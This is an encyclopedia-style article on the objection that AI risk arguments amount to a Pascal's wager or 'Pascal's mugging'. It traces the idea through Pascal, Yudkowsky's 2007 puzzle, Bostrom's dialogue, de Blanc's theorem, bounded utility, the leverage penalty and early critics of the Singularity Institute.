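# The objection that AI risk is a Pascal's wager over tiny probabilities

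## What does it mean to call AI risk a Pascal's wager?

Pascal's wager is a seventeenth-century argument that betting on God is worthwhile even for someone who thinks God probably does not exist, because the reward is infinite if God does exist. Since about 2010, critics of people who warn about advanced artificial intelligence have used the name as an objection. They say these people multiply a minuscule probability of disaster by an astronomical loss and treat the large product as a reason to act. Many critics prefer the phrase "Pascal's mugging", which comes from a puzzle that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2007 and which people now apply loosely to any argument from small chances and huge stakes.

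The feared catastrophe is that a machine far more capable than people, with values that conflict with theirs, will end the conflict by exterminating humanity, as Leben sums it up in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*. The Singularity Institute, a charity that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 to speed up the development of AI, turned to the dangers of advanced AI some years later and became an early source of this warning. It took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

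### Expected value

To find the expected value of a choice, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Alan Hájek's *Pascal's Wager*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a coin game that costs $1 to play. You win $3 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so you end up either $2 ahead or $1 behind. The expected value of playing is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2), or 50 cents. Not playing has an expected value of zero, so you should play. If the prize were $2, playing would also have an expected value of zero, and it would make no difference whether you played.

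Philosophers usually use utility instead of dollars. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, so that we can compare choices. The standard rule in decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, is to take the option with the highest expected utility.

Under that rule, a bet stays exactly as good if you halve the chance of winning and double the prize. This seems obviously right for a coin flip, but the rule sets no limit on how far you can go. You can keep halving and doubling until the chance of winning is one in a trillion trillion, and under the rule the bet is still as good as it was at the start.

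### The wager and its two faults

Pascal left the argument in rough notes, which editors published after his death in the *Pensées* (1670). He did not offer a proof that God exists. He thought that reason could not settle the matter, and that everyone has to live one way or the other regardless. "You must wager. It is not optional", writes Pascal, in *The Wager*. If God exists, a life of faith earns infinite happiness. Every other outcome, on the usual reading, is finite:

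| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on God | infinite | some finite amount |
| Bet against God | some finite amount | some finite amount |

If the probability that God exists is *p*, the expected utility of betting on God is infinity times *p*, plus something finite. That total is infinite for any *p* above zero. The expected utility of betting against God is finite, so betting on God has the higher expected utility however small *p* is, as long as it isn't zero.

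Under Pascal's wager, someone who gives God one chance in a trillion of existing has as strong a reason to bet on God as someone who gives even odds. As The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal's Wager* points out, most versions of the argument don't assess the evidence for or against God. That is a large part of why the comparison stings when critics apply it to AI, because it implies that people who worry about AI risk are skipping the question of whether they are right.

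One objection to the wager is that there are other possible gods, and they offer opposite rewards for the same act. Going to Mass might earn eternal bliss from one god and eternal punishment from another. Denis Diderot made the point in 1746, saying that an imam could reason in the same way. James Cargile showed in 1966 how easy it is to invent such rivals. For every real number, we can conceive of a god who likes contemplating that number more than anything else and presumably rewards those who please him. Defenders of Pascal answer that some gods are more probable than others, and that when several bets all have infinite expected value, you should choose the one most likely to succeed. That may well be right, but it requires evidence about which gods are more probable, and the wager was attractive because it seemed to need no evidence.

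The other fault is that the infinite payoff swamps every probability, even those Pascal would have wanted to distinguish. Suppose you toss a coin and bet on God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this plan has the same expected value as a firm commitment. So does betting on God only if your lottery ticket wins. Hájek extends the point to a person who ignores the whole question and goes out for a hamburger. That person still has some small chance of coming to believe later, and that chance times infinity is also infinity. Every act therefore ties for first place, and the rule no longer favors faith. Doubting Pascal's premises doesn't help much, because anyone who gives them even a tiny positive probability must still include the infinite payoff in their calculation.

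### The objection, step by step

People made wager-like arguments about technology well before anyone called AI risk a Pascal's wager. In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich criticised an argument that all recombinant DNA research should be banned if there was "even the smallest possibility" of creating a killer bacterium. Thirty years later the German chemist Otto Rössler sued CERN, the European physics laboratory, arguing that its new Large Hadron Collider might make a miniature black hole and destroy the Earth. Most physicists called this extremely unlikely, but Leben notes that none of them declared it utterly impossible. If any chance above zero is enough when everything could be lost, the collider should have stayed off.

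The objection to AI risk has the same shape. Written out, it goes like this:

1. The probability that AI will destroy humanity, or that a given effort will prevent this, is tiny.
2. The people who give the warning put the loss at an astronomical figure, because they count all the future lives that extinction would prevent.
3. A tiny probability multiplied by an astronomical loss is still a large number.
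4. So, if we choose by expected value, we must act on the warning, ahead of problems that are certain and close at hand.
5. But the same multiplication would support any demand whatever, so long as the person who makes the demand names a big enough loss.
6. A form of reasoning that supports any demand gives us no reason to meet this one.

The first four steps are what the critics take the other side to be arguing, and the last two are the critics' reply. Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, illustrates the reply in *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*. If people paid whenever the promised stakes were high enough, he writes, all the planet's resources would go to con artists who claimed to be aliens in need of help, and its productivity would collapse to almost nothing. His polite answer to such a person is that he is willing to help aliens in principle, so he can't afford to waste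 the money on an impostor.

The objection is appealing because you can make it without knowing anything about AI, just by noticing a resemblance to Pascal's wager. Its weakest point is that the resemblance depends on the probability being tiny, which is a claim about AI that somebody has to defend. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2009) complained that people dismiss gambles as Pascal's wagers just because the payoff is very large. A large payoff does not make the probability small or create an opposite possibility that cancels the first one.

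As with Pascal's rival gods, it is fair to ask whether there is an opposite possibility in the case of AI. Leben, a philosopher writing in 2020, first builds a version of the wager that is closer to Pascal's than most. Its premises are that any plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite benefit, that the destruction of humanity would be an infinite loss, and that there is a plausible chance AI will destroy humanity. It follows that the risks of AI outweigh whatever good it might do. (The word "plausible" is meant to exclude cases like Rössler's black hole.) Leben finds all of these premises credible. He then adds a second catastrophe that he also finds plausible, in which humanity dies out because it never built a superintelligent machine and could not survive some other threat without one. He concludes that the two infinite losses cancel, leaving only the ordinary benefits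 of AI, such as an end to poverty and disease, which favour building it.

The infinite losses don't quite cancel as Leben describes. If both options carry some chance of an infinite loss, both have an expected value of minus infinity, and adding a finite benefit, such as the end of poverty, doesn't change that. To choose between them, Leben needs a further rule that lets finite goods count when the infinite losses are equal, and he doesn't supply one.

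Replacing the infinite loss with a very large finite one, such as a number of lives, solves this problem and much else that was wrong with Pascal's original. Half the chance is now worth half as much, so the coin toss and the hamburger no longer have the same expected value as real commitment. The two catastrophes also no longer cancel automatically. If building AI adds five percentage points to the risk of extinction and removes one, the net effect is a four-point increase, and we need evidence to judge whether those figures are right. But a finite loss can still be large enough to dominate the calculation at any probability a person is likely to write down, and critics think AI risk shares this problem with Pascal's wager.

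### Baseline risk, the chance of making a difference, and the stakes

The claim that "the probability is tiny" can refer to two different probabilities, and people on both sides switch between them. The baseline risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens if nobody does anything further. For AI, people often call this p(doom). The chance of making a difference is the probability that a given act, donation or policy prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. If a policy would lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9%, the baseline risk is 10% and the chance of making a difference is 0.1%. The stakes are how much would be lost, which includes the people alive at the time and, if one counts astronomical stakes, all later generations too.

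The expected value of an act is its chance of making a difference multiplied by the stakes. Baseline risk only limits that chance, because an act cannot remove more risk than there is.

*AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley 2026) uses a story to distinguish the probability of a catastrophe from the probability that your action prevents it. God will toss a coin at the end of time. If it lands heads, everyone goes to heaven, and if it lands tails, everyone goes to hell. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is perhaps one chance in a "bajillion" that he can do it, but he points out that the fate of ten bajillion people depends on the coin. When you object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be, since the chance of hell is 50%. Handing over the wallet is still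 foolish, because it almost certainly won't change how the coin lands. Thornley thinks an ordinary person has a far better chance of affecting what happens with AI than the stranger has of controlling the coin, but he argues that a high p(doom) doesn't by itself answer the Pascal's mugging objection.

The stakes vary just as much from one speaker to the next. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) considers whether mathematicians should work on AI safety and remarks that if they could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That figure counts only the more than eight billion people now alive, not future generations. The 0.1% is what mathematicians might achieve together. If a thousand of them shared the credit equally, each would account for a one-in-a-million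 reduction, worth about eight thousand lives in expectation.

### How small is small?

The worry about astronomical stakes is easiest to see with numbers used in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (Lewis 2023). A 10⁻²⁰ chance (one in a hundred billion billion) of gaining 10⁴⁰ units of value has an expected value of 10²⁰ units, the same as receiving 10²⁰ units for certain. A rule of maximizing expected value therefore treats the two options as equally good. Most people find that very hard to accept, because the gamble will almost certainly yield nothing. Also, nobody can check the probability or the size of the gain. If a sceptic says the probability is really a million times lower, someone defending the gamble can reply that the future might be a million times larger, which leaves the expected value unchanged.

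The table compares that probability with two others. The coin column shows about how many heads in a row would be equally unlikely with a fair coin, and the last two columns each multiply the probability by a different size of loss.

| Probability of the loss | Heads in a row | Expected loss if 8 billion lives are at stake | Expected loss if 10⁴⁰ units are at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 3 | 800 million lives | 10³⁹ units |
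| One in a million | 20 | 8,000 lives | 10³⁴ units |
| 10⁻²⁰ | about 66 | less than a billionth of one life | 10²⁰ units |

The 10⁻²⁰ risk is negligible if only the living are at stake, so no special principle is needed to dismiss it, but it is too large to ignore if 10⁴⁰ units are at stake. Critics therefore object to the combination of tiny probabilities and astronomical stakes, and it matters a great deal which row a speaker has in mind.

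People use "small" for the probabilities in all three rows. Issawiki's *Pascal's mugging and AI safety* notes that some people call 1% a very small probability, while the puzzle behind the phrase "Pascal's mugging" involves astronomically smaller ones. One in a million is five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below 10% and fourteen above 10⁻²⁰, so it is much closer to a 10% risk than to the kind of number that makes expected value look absurd. Airlines routinely deal with risks this small. By Lewis's rough estimate, the chance that an engine failure leads to a fatal crash is below one in a million per flight, yet pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. Where exactly a probability becomes too small to bother with is a separate dispute.

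Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, according to The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*. He may be badly wrong, but a person who believes that figure is not relying on a tiny probability. To answer him, a critic has to show either that the figure is wrong or that nothing he could do would change the risk.

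Lewis reports hearing from people who put the risk at one in a thousand, or one in ten thousand, and conclude that they would be falling for Pascal's wager if they worked on it. He thinks they misunderstand what a lower probability implies. Other things equal, a risk a hundred times smaller makes the work a hundred times less valuable, so some other use of a career may be better. But that is an ordinary comparison of expected value, which could count against any job.

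## Where does the phrase "Pascal's mugging" come from?

Yudkowsky coined the phrase on 19 October 2007 in *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He was already a leading voice on the dangers of AI, and the post describes a fault that an AI's own reasoning might have. He did not mean the phrase as a label for weak arguments about AI. At the end of the post, he writes that he had discussed a variant of the problem in the summer of 2006 with Nick Hay, Peter de Blanc and Marcello Herreshoff. None of them had found an answer that satisfied him, so he offered the problem to any analytic philosophers who read the blog.

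### A short message can name a huge number

The puzzle starts from a formal version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief. In Solomonoff induction, a theory of learning that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, each hypothesis is a computer program. Its prior, the probability you give it before you look at the evidence for it, is about 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the prior. A 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million, and raising it to even odds takes evidence about a million times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

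This looks strict, but it penalises only the length of the program. It takes no account of how long the program runs or how much memory it uses, so a very short program can describe a gigantic universe. To show how gigantic, Yudkowsky uses a notation that the computer scientist Donald Knuth invented for very large numbers. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, and each further arrow means repeating the operation before it:

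- 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), a tower of threes 7,625,597,484,987 layers high
- 3^^^^3 = 3^^^(3^^^3)

The tower for 3^^3 has three layers, and you work it out from the top. 3 cubed is 27, and 3 to the power of 27 is about 7.6 trillion. A fourth layer gives 3 to the power of 7.6 trillion, a number with about 3.6 trillion digits. The number of atoms in the known universe, about 10⁸⁰, has only 81 digits. The tower for 3^^^3 has about 7.6 trillion layers. You can reach 3^^^^3 with a list that starts with 3, in which each later entry is a tower of threes as high as the entry before it. The second entry is 3^^3, the third is 3^^^3, and 3^^^^3 is entry number 3^^^3.

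Nobody can picture this number, but its name is six characters long and a small program could compute it with unlimited time and memory.

Suppose a stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The program for his story has to describe an outer universe with enormous computers, a simulation inside it that contains our world, and a line of communication between the stranger and someone outside. Say all of that takes a million bits. The prior is then 2 to the power of minus one million, or about one in 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰. But once the program describes all that, increasing the number of victims from one to 3^^^^3 takes only a few more bits, so the stakes grow far faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky suggests writing a decimal point, then a string of zeros as long as the Bible, then a 1. Multiplying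 that fraction by 3^^^^3 still gives, for all practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

### Why it was a problem about AI

Most people would refuse to pay the mugger. Yudkowsky would too, and he writes that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, but he could not state the rule that made refusing correct. People can manage without such a rule because something stops us from following a calculation to an absurd end. An AI that calculated expected utility by this method would have no such safeguard unless its designers identified it and built it in. Otherwise, if a philosopher tried the mugging on the AI as a joke, it might give the remote chance of 3^^^^3 deaths priority over the fate of the Earth.

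He considered a penalty that would make hypotheses less probable if they need a lot of time or memory to compute. This would make the mugger's claim too improbable to act on, but he doubted that probability works this way. A universe of real galaxies takes far more computation than one where the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, so anyone who accepted the penalty would have reason to believe in the backdrop.

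Several readers replied in the comments that the possibilities cancel out, since the stranger might, for example, kill all those people because you paid him. One reader pointed out that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might also cause a near-infinity of deaths in some outer world, yet nobody avoids typing it. This resembles the reply about Pascal's rival gods, but because the stakes here are finite, the possibilities cancel only if their probabilities match almost perfectly. Yudkowsky answered that an AI would calculate the two probabilities without wanting them to be equal, and even the slightest difference, multiplied by 3^^^^3, would outweigh everything else. The stranger's words are also at least weak evidence that he will do as he says rather than the opposite.

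### Bostrom's dialogue

The puzzle reached academic philosophy two years later, when the journal *Analysis* published a three-page dialogue by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, which credits Yudkowsky with the name in a footnote. In Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun meets Blaise Pascal in a dark alley. He offers to come to Pascal's house the next day and pay back double if Pascal hands over his wallet. Pascal refuses, and refuses again when the mugger offers ten times the value.

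The mugger asks how likely he is to keep his promise, and Pascal says perhaps one in a thousand. The mugger replies that Pascal should then accept an offer of 2,000 times the contents of his wallet, which holds 10 livres. Pascal reasonably objects that the mugger is much less likely to pay 20,000 livres than 100, since he doubts that the man has that much money.

The mugger then offers utility instead of money. Pascal believes in maximising expected utility. He counts utility in happy days of life, with no upper limit, and considers 2,000 happy days twice as good as 1,000. The mugger claims to be an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension" who can grant any finite amount of utility. Pascal puts the chance that this is true and that the mugger will keep any promise he makes, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days for the 10 livres,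 which Pascal values at one happy day. The offer is therefore worth 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days in expectation, against the one he would give up. Pascal cannot find a flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

Before handing over his wallet, Pascal wonders whether he has become confused about infinity, as critics of his wager have suggested. The mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite", so the objections to the wager that depend on an infinite payoff don't apply.

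Pascal's mistake is to assign the same probability to every promise the mugger might make. Earlier in the conversation, he doubted the larger payment more than the smaller one. If his doubt had kept growing at least as fast as the promised reward, no offer would have been worth taking. The leverage penalty, the solution Yudkowsky came to favour, addresses whether such growing doubt is justified.

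Yudkowsky (2013) thought Bostrom's numbers were too small to show the problem. In *Pascal's Muggle*, posted in May of that year, he says he would happily assign a probability below one in 10¹⁸ to a random stranger having such powers. Even an offer to save a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰) might not outweigh its own improbability, because 332 bits of complexity lower the prior to about one in a googol, and a story about magic from another universe could easily need that many. But to offset an offer to save a googolplex lives (a 1 followed by a googol zeros), the story would have to be about a googol bits long, which is absurd for something a person can say in a sentence.

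### De Blanc's theorem

Two months after Yudkowsky's post, Peter de Blanc, one of the people from the 2006 conversations, proved that expected utility can break down even without a mugger if utility has no limit. Deciding never to pay muggers therefore doesn't fully avoid the problem.

The St. Petersburg paradox, a puzzle about a coin game, shows the kind of breakdown Yudkowsky had in mind. You toss a coin until it lands heads. You win $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so each possible result adds $1 to the expected value. There are infinitely many possible results, so the expected value is infinite even though every prize is finite. Yudkowsky dismissed the paradox in the comments under his post because a real casino would run out of money. An agent that takes every possible universe seriously can't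 dismiss it so easily, because some of those universes have enough money.

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent facing an unknown environment. The agent chooses a number as its input and the environment returns another number. The theorem has three conditions:

1. The agent gives some positive probability to every computable environment that fits what it has observed so far.
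2. Those probabilities never fall below some positive floor that a computer could calculate from the environment's program. The floor can be as low as you like and can drop as fast as you like from one program to the next, as long as it is computable. Solomonoff's 2 to the power of minus the length would do.
3. The agent's utility has no limit, and its size always stays at or above some computable function that also has no limit.

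Under these conditions, the expected utility of any input the agent has not yet tried is undefined. If the utility function is computable, it gives well-defined expected utilities if and only if it is bounded, meaning that the utility of every outcome stays within fixed upper and lower limits.

De Blanc's proof puts the mugger's argument in mathematical form. It lists all possible programs and, for each position in the list, takes the largest number that any program up to that point returns for the input in question. This maximum, a close relative of the Busy Beaver function, grows so fast that it overtakes every computable function infinitely often. De Blanc then builds a sequence of environments that agree with everything the agent has seen, but whose utility for the new input is at least as large as these maximums. Because the lower bound on the environments' probabilities is computable,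 the probabilities cannot shrink fast enough to offset the growth in utility. Probability times utility is therefore at least 1 in absolute value infinitely often, so the sum of these products cannot converge to a finite value.

A second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), extended the result to an agent that repeatedly acts and observes, and chooses between whole policies. If the agent's utility has a lower limit but no upper one, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. This brings back the problem with Pascal's wager that going out for a hamburger has the same expected utility as going to Mass, although no single outcome in de Blanc's setup is infinitely good.

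The theorem covers only agents whose utility depends on what they perceive. De Blanc calls this perhaps the most questionable assumption in the 2009 paper, and compares it to assuming that someone cares about their perception of their family and friends rather than the people themselves. He lists four ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The agent could care about the world rather than its perceptions, though the sum might then diverge for other reasons. It could also have a utility function that no computer can calculate, rule out some computable environments, or have a bounded utility function, which he thinks may be the simplest option.

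### Bounded utility

If utility has an upper limit, the mugger can't always make up for a low probability by promising a larger reward. Suppose Bostrom's Pascal could never value any outcome above a trillion happy days. A one-in-10-quadrillion chance of any reward is then worth at most a ten-thousandth of a happy day to him, so he keeps his wallet.

*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* attributes a separate argument for a limit on utility, one that doesn't involve muggers, to the game theorist Robert Aumann. The choice is between a long and happy life and a lottery ticket that almost always brings something worse. If utility has no limit, then for any chance of winning, however small, some prize is big enough to make the ticket the better choice. Aumann found this unbelievable and concluded that utilities must be bounded.

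A ceiling on utility does not have to change which of two certain outcomes is better. In the comments under *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 LessWrong post, one reader worried that an agent with bounded utility would rather save a million people and receive a dollar than save a million and one people. Another replied that you can compress an unlimited scale into a finite range while keeping all outcomes in the same order. Saving the extra person still beats the dollar, and only the agent's choices between gambles change.

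The objections concern those choices between gambles. Suppose a scale flattens out so much that saving a trillion lives scores less than 1% higher than saving half a trillion. An agent with this scale would rather save half a trillion people for certain than take a 99% chance of saving a trillion. The second half a trillion people then barely count, and it's hard to explain to any one of them why their life matters less because so many others are in danger. When one early reader of *Pascal's Mugging* remarked that killing 3^^^^^3 puppies doesn't feel much worse than killing 3^^^^3, Yudkowsky gave him a mock prize for scope insensitivity, the tendency to feel much the same however many victims there are.

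Bounded utility also protects Pascal only if the bound is low enough. If his were 10²⁰ happy days, he would still lose his wallet, since the mugger offered only 10¹⁸. A lower bound protects against more muggers, but it also makes an agent indifferent to larger differences between real catastrophes. Bounded utility therefore repairs the mathematics only for someone who can accept it as a description of what they value. A person who thinks that every life counts equally, however many there are, would have to change their ethics to avoid the hypothetical mugging.

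### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested changing the probabilities instead of the values, because one person can very rarely determine the fate of a vast number of others. If at most ten people can be solely responsible for what happens to a crowd, and each person's fate is decided on at most ten occasions, then someone picked at random has at most a 100/*X* chance of being solely responsible for the fate of *X* people. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty, which lowers a hypothesis's prior probability in proportion to the number of people it would let you affect.

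The mugger's number then cancels out. If he multiplies the victims by a trillion, the prior falls by a factor of a trillion, and the expected harm stays the same. De Blanc's theorem also does not apply under the penalty, because probabilities that always fall in proportion to utility cannot stay above any computable floor.

Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* raises a serious objection to the idea that your prior for being able to affect a given number of lives should shrink in proportion to that number. (A Muggle, in the Harry Potter books, is a person without magic.) A stranger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and you refuse because your prior for having that much influence is one in a googolplex. He then tears open the sky, and people in the next street scream at the sight, but you still refuse. Overcoming such a prior takes about a googol bits of evidence. By Yudkowsky's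 rough figure, your eyes send your brain a megabit per second, or about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits over a century, so nothing you could ever see would change your mind.

The same thing can happen without magic. In the next scene of the post, a physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, so people alive now could affect them all. Anyone who applied the penalty strictly would have to reject the equations, however strong the telescope evidence was.

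Yudkowsky found a partial fix. Suppose the stranger promises to save *X* lives, and the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth. Seeing it raises the probability that he is telling the truth from 1/*X* to a billion/*X*, so paying him saves a billion lives in expectation. You now respond in proportion to the strength of the evidence, but you also hand over the money while almost certain that it will achieve nothing, which made Yudkowsky uneasy. He says that he would conclude that his prior had been wrong and start listening to the stranger. He admits that this breaks the formal rules for updating probabilities, but defends it by arguing that no real reasoner can work out everything their beliefs imply.

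The leverage penalty also needs the complexity penalty. With the leverage penalty alone, a stranger's bare promise would be worth about one life, however many lives he named, so paying him five dollars would be worthwhile. There would also be infinitely many such promises to add up, each worth about one life, so the sum would again have no finite value. Yudkowsky thought that the two penalties together should solve this, and he called the combination his best current idea and the problem "wide-open".

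He also worked out what the penalty would mean for efforts to prevent human extinction. Suppose the reachable universe could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that this depends on the hundred billion or so humans who have ever lived. The prior for being one of those humans is then about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming it takes 226 bits of evidence, which he thinks you get almost immediately by looking around the room, since hardly anyone else in the history of the universe would see what you see. So in his view, stakes of this size don't cause the problem he had in mind in 2007, and the penalty is no reason to ignore them.

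This seems right as far as being human is concerned. He then says that the experience of donating to a charity that works on extinction risk can identify you as one of perhaps ten thousand people who contribute to saving the future. But from that experience you learn only that you donated, not whether the charity's work makes any difference. A sceptic can accept everything he says about looking around the room and still doubt that it does.

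*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends a simpler version, which is to be extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. Its author considers it obvious that refusing to pay is not irrational, but concedes that a prior which penalises huge payoffs can still lead to taking some long-shot gambles, and that evidence might one day count against it.

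### How the meaning drifted

By 2013, Yudkowsky regretted having invented the phrase. He complained in *Pascal's Muggle* that people had begun to use it for the feeling of being mugged when a charity describes very high stakes, whether or not the probability is low. Two years later, *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* began by setting aside a "bastardized version" of the term that had become popular, meaning any argument that combines low probabilities with huge stakes. Its example was a small chance of stopping unsafe AI, weighed against an astronomical loss. The paper instead addressed the original problem of how to build an AI that uses expected utility and behaves sensibly, and proposed ignoring probabilities below a certain threshold.

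The looser meaning leaves out what made the original puzzle hard. Yudkowsky's mugger can raise the stakes without limit by naming a bigger number, and the complexity of his story hardly changes. Someone who warns that AI could kill eight billion people can't do this, because only about eight billion people are alive. Even a speaker who counts all future generations is limited to the number of people the reachable universe could support. Those totals can still make a very small probability look decisive, but they don't make expected utility undefined.

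The people who broadened the term had some excuse, however. Bostrom's dialogue, the version in the philosophy journals, contains no up-arrows, and its Pascal gives up his wallet for a chance of one in 10 quadrillion. Anyone who learned the phrase there could reasonably apply it to a charity that claimed a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of saving 10¹⁸ lives. Applying it to a risk of one in a million is much harder to justify, because that is ten billion times more likely than the mugger's story.

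## What did the early critics of AI risk say about tiny probabilities?

Most of the early critics had one charity in mind, the Singularity Institute, and they were usually objecting to something its supporters told possible donors. In August 2010, for example, a reader commented on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) that a gift to reduce existential risk makes sense only if you can be confident that the charity's work is effective. The reader worried that the charity might cause the end of life while trying to prevent it. Paul Crowley answered that anyone who believes in "shut up and multiply" doesn't need to be confident. The slogan means trusting an expected value calculation over a gut feeling, and it was popular on LessWrong, the discussion site where many of the institute's supporters wrote. On this view, a donor only has to believe that the gift would lower the risk on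 average.

For an ordinary charity, that condition would be far too weak, because a gift that slightly lowers some risk is still a poor one if the money would do more good elsewhere. The condition is enough only if the stakes are so large that any reduction in risk beats every alternative, and this is the step that reminded people of Pascal.

### Estimates without data

Alexander Kruel, a German blogger who called himself XiXiDu on LessWrong, was one of the first to press the institute's supporters on their numbers. By mid-August 2010 he had posted *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, using the institute's abbreviation at the time. He wrote that he could follow much of the reasoning, but that the estimates seemed to be supported only by one another, like a "castle in the air". He asked where the data behind the estimates was, why nobody outside the group had reviewed the argument, and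 why AI researchers such as Marvin Minsky weren't worried enough to support the institute.

Kruel said in that post that he couldn't judge the probability, not that it was tiny. A probability you can't judge might turn out to be large. In the comments he even mentioned that he donated. Yudkowsky told him to compare the options by expected value and give everything to the highest one. This didn't help Kruel much, since his complaint was that he had no way to find the probabilities.

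In a later post, *People neglect small probability events*, he turned to Pascal's mugging and suggested that arguments about how likely an AI catastrophe is are unproductive because people ignore probabilities below a certain threshold. His evidence was an experiment with the coin game from the St. Petersburg paradox. Nicholas Bernoulli, who posed the problem in 1713, had suggested that people treat very long runs as impossible. The experimenters asked students what they would pay to play versions of the game with different maximum prizes. Each extra toss adds half a euro to the expected value, so the bids should have kept rising, but they stopped once the extra prizes had a probability below 1/16.

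Kruel was quoting Robin Hanson's blog post about the experiment. Hanson doubted that the students simply ignored unlikely prizes, and suspected that they limited how many possibilities they considered at once. Either way, a coin game for a few euros is weak evidence about how people treat catastrophes, since most homeowners insure against fires that are much less likely than one in sixteen.

Kruel also borrowed Yudkowsky's remark about the mugger, writing that most people would sooner question their grasp of rationality than give five dollars to an AI risk charity because a calculation told them to. He admitted that nobody could show why a person who maximises expected utility should refuse. He was referring mainly to the baseline risk, since he wrote of an aversion to options with "a low probability of being factual". But he called the risk vague at least as often as he called it small,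 and said he was making no claim about how real it was.

### A sure small good

In the summer of 2010, the mathematician John Baez, who had spent much of his career on abstract algebra and quantum gravity, decided to do something more useful. He interviewed people, including Yudkowsky, to help him choose what to work on. The interviews appeared on his blog in 2011, and readers on LessWrong wanted to know why he wasn't persuaded to put AI first.

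When Baez discussed where to give $100,000, he granted that some charities probably had a lower chance of doing good but a much higher expected value. But it would take him a while to find one he trusted, and he hadn't done the work. He also thought you shouldn't always maximise expected utility "if you only live once", because averages matter most when you make the same small bet over and over. If he could, he would put the money into his retirement account, which would free him to try risky and potentially very good things himself.

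The remark about living once is appealing. If you play a favourable coin game a thousand times, your average winnings per game will almost certainly be close to the expected value, but if you play once, you get a single outcome rather than the average.

A commenter under *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)* replied by citing a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If your choices between gambles are consistent in a few specified ways, you are choosing as if you maximised the expected value of some utility function. The theorem applies to a single bet as much as to a thousand. The function already includes your dislike of risking money, because a second million dollars is worth less to you than the first, so you can't also be cautious about risking utility itself.

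Baez conceded that he had put his point badly. He answered that the theorem assumes a person can rank all the options, while in real life we make many important choices only once and without time to list the options, especially when changing careers. To restate his view, he imagined choosing between working on AI, with a "very tiny chance" of a very large good effect, and teaching mathematics to university students, with a high chance of a small one. He might choose teaching where someone else would choose AI, and he didn't think either person need be irrational.

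The commenter asked how Baez could justify choosing one option over another if he didn't know how to rank them. It's a fair question, but everyone has to choose a career without a complete ranking, and picking the option you understand best is at least defensible. Another reader suggested that Baez might value being sure that he had made some difference. That would be consistent too, but a group of people who all choose this way can save fewer lives on average. Suppose a thousand people each choose between saving one life for certain and taking a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving ten thousand. If they all choose the certain option, they save a thousand lives. If they all gamble, and their gambles are independent, they save ten thousand on average, with about a 63% chance that at least one of them succeeds. The group makes a thousand gambles even though each person makes only one. The example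 doesn't carry over neatly to AI, where there may be only one catastrophe to avert and everyone's efforts might fail for the same reason.

Baez used "tiny" to describe the chance that his own work on AI would make a difference. He didn't claim that AI was unlikely to be dangerous. Yudkowsky himself had used the phrase "tiny probabilities" in the interview when he explained why the survival of intelligent life outweighs the survival of species. Baez wrote that the interview helped persuade him not to do "environmentalism" in the customary sense, and to look for something new that used his mathematics.

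### "But if there's even a chance …"

Holden Karnofsky, one of the two heads of GiveWell, had the more practical question of whether to recommend the Singularity Institute, which supporters kept asking his organisation to evaluate. GiveWell (2011) asked the institute that February whether substantially more funding would lead to substantially more activity. The institute replied that it had no immediate plans for more funding, although it wanted a reserve and one of its projects needed money. In a passage that Kruel later quoted, GiveWell said it accepted many of the institute's controversial premises but was far from convinced that the institute had the right team or approach. Some people had argued that such doubts didn't matter because the project was worthwhile even at "an infinitesimal probability of success", an argument GiveWell called a Pascal's mugging.

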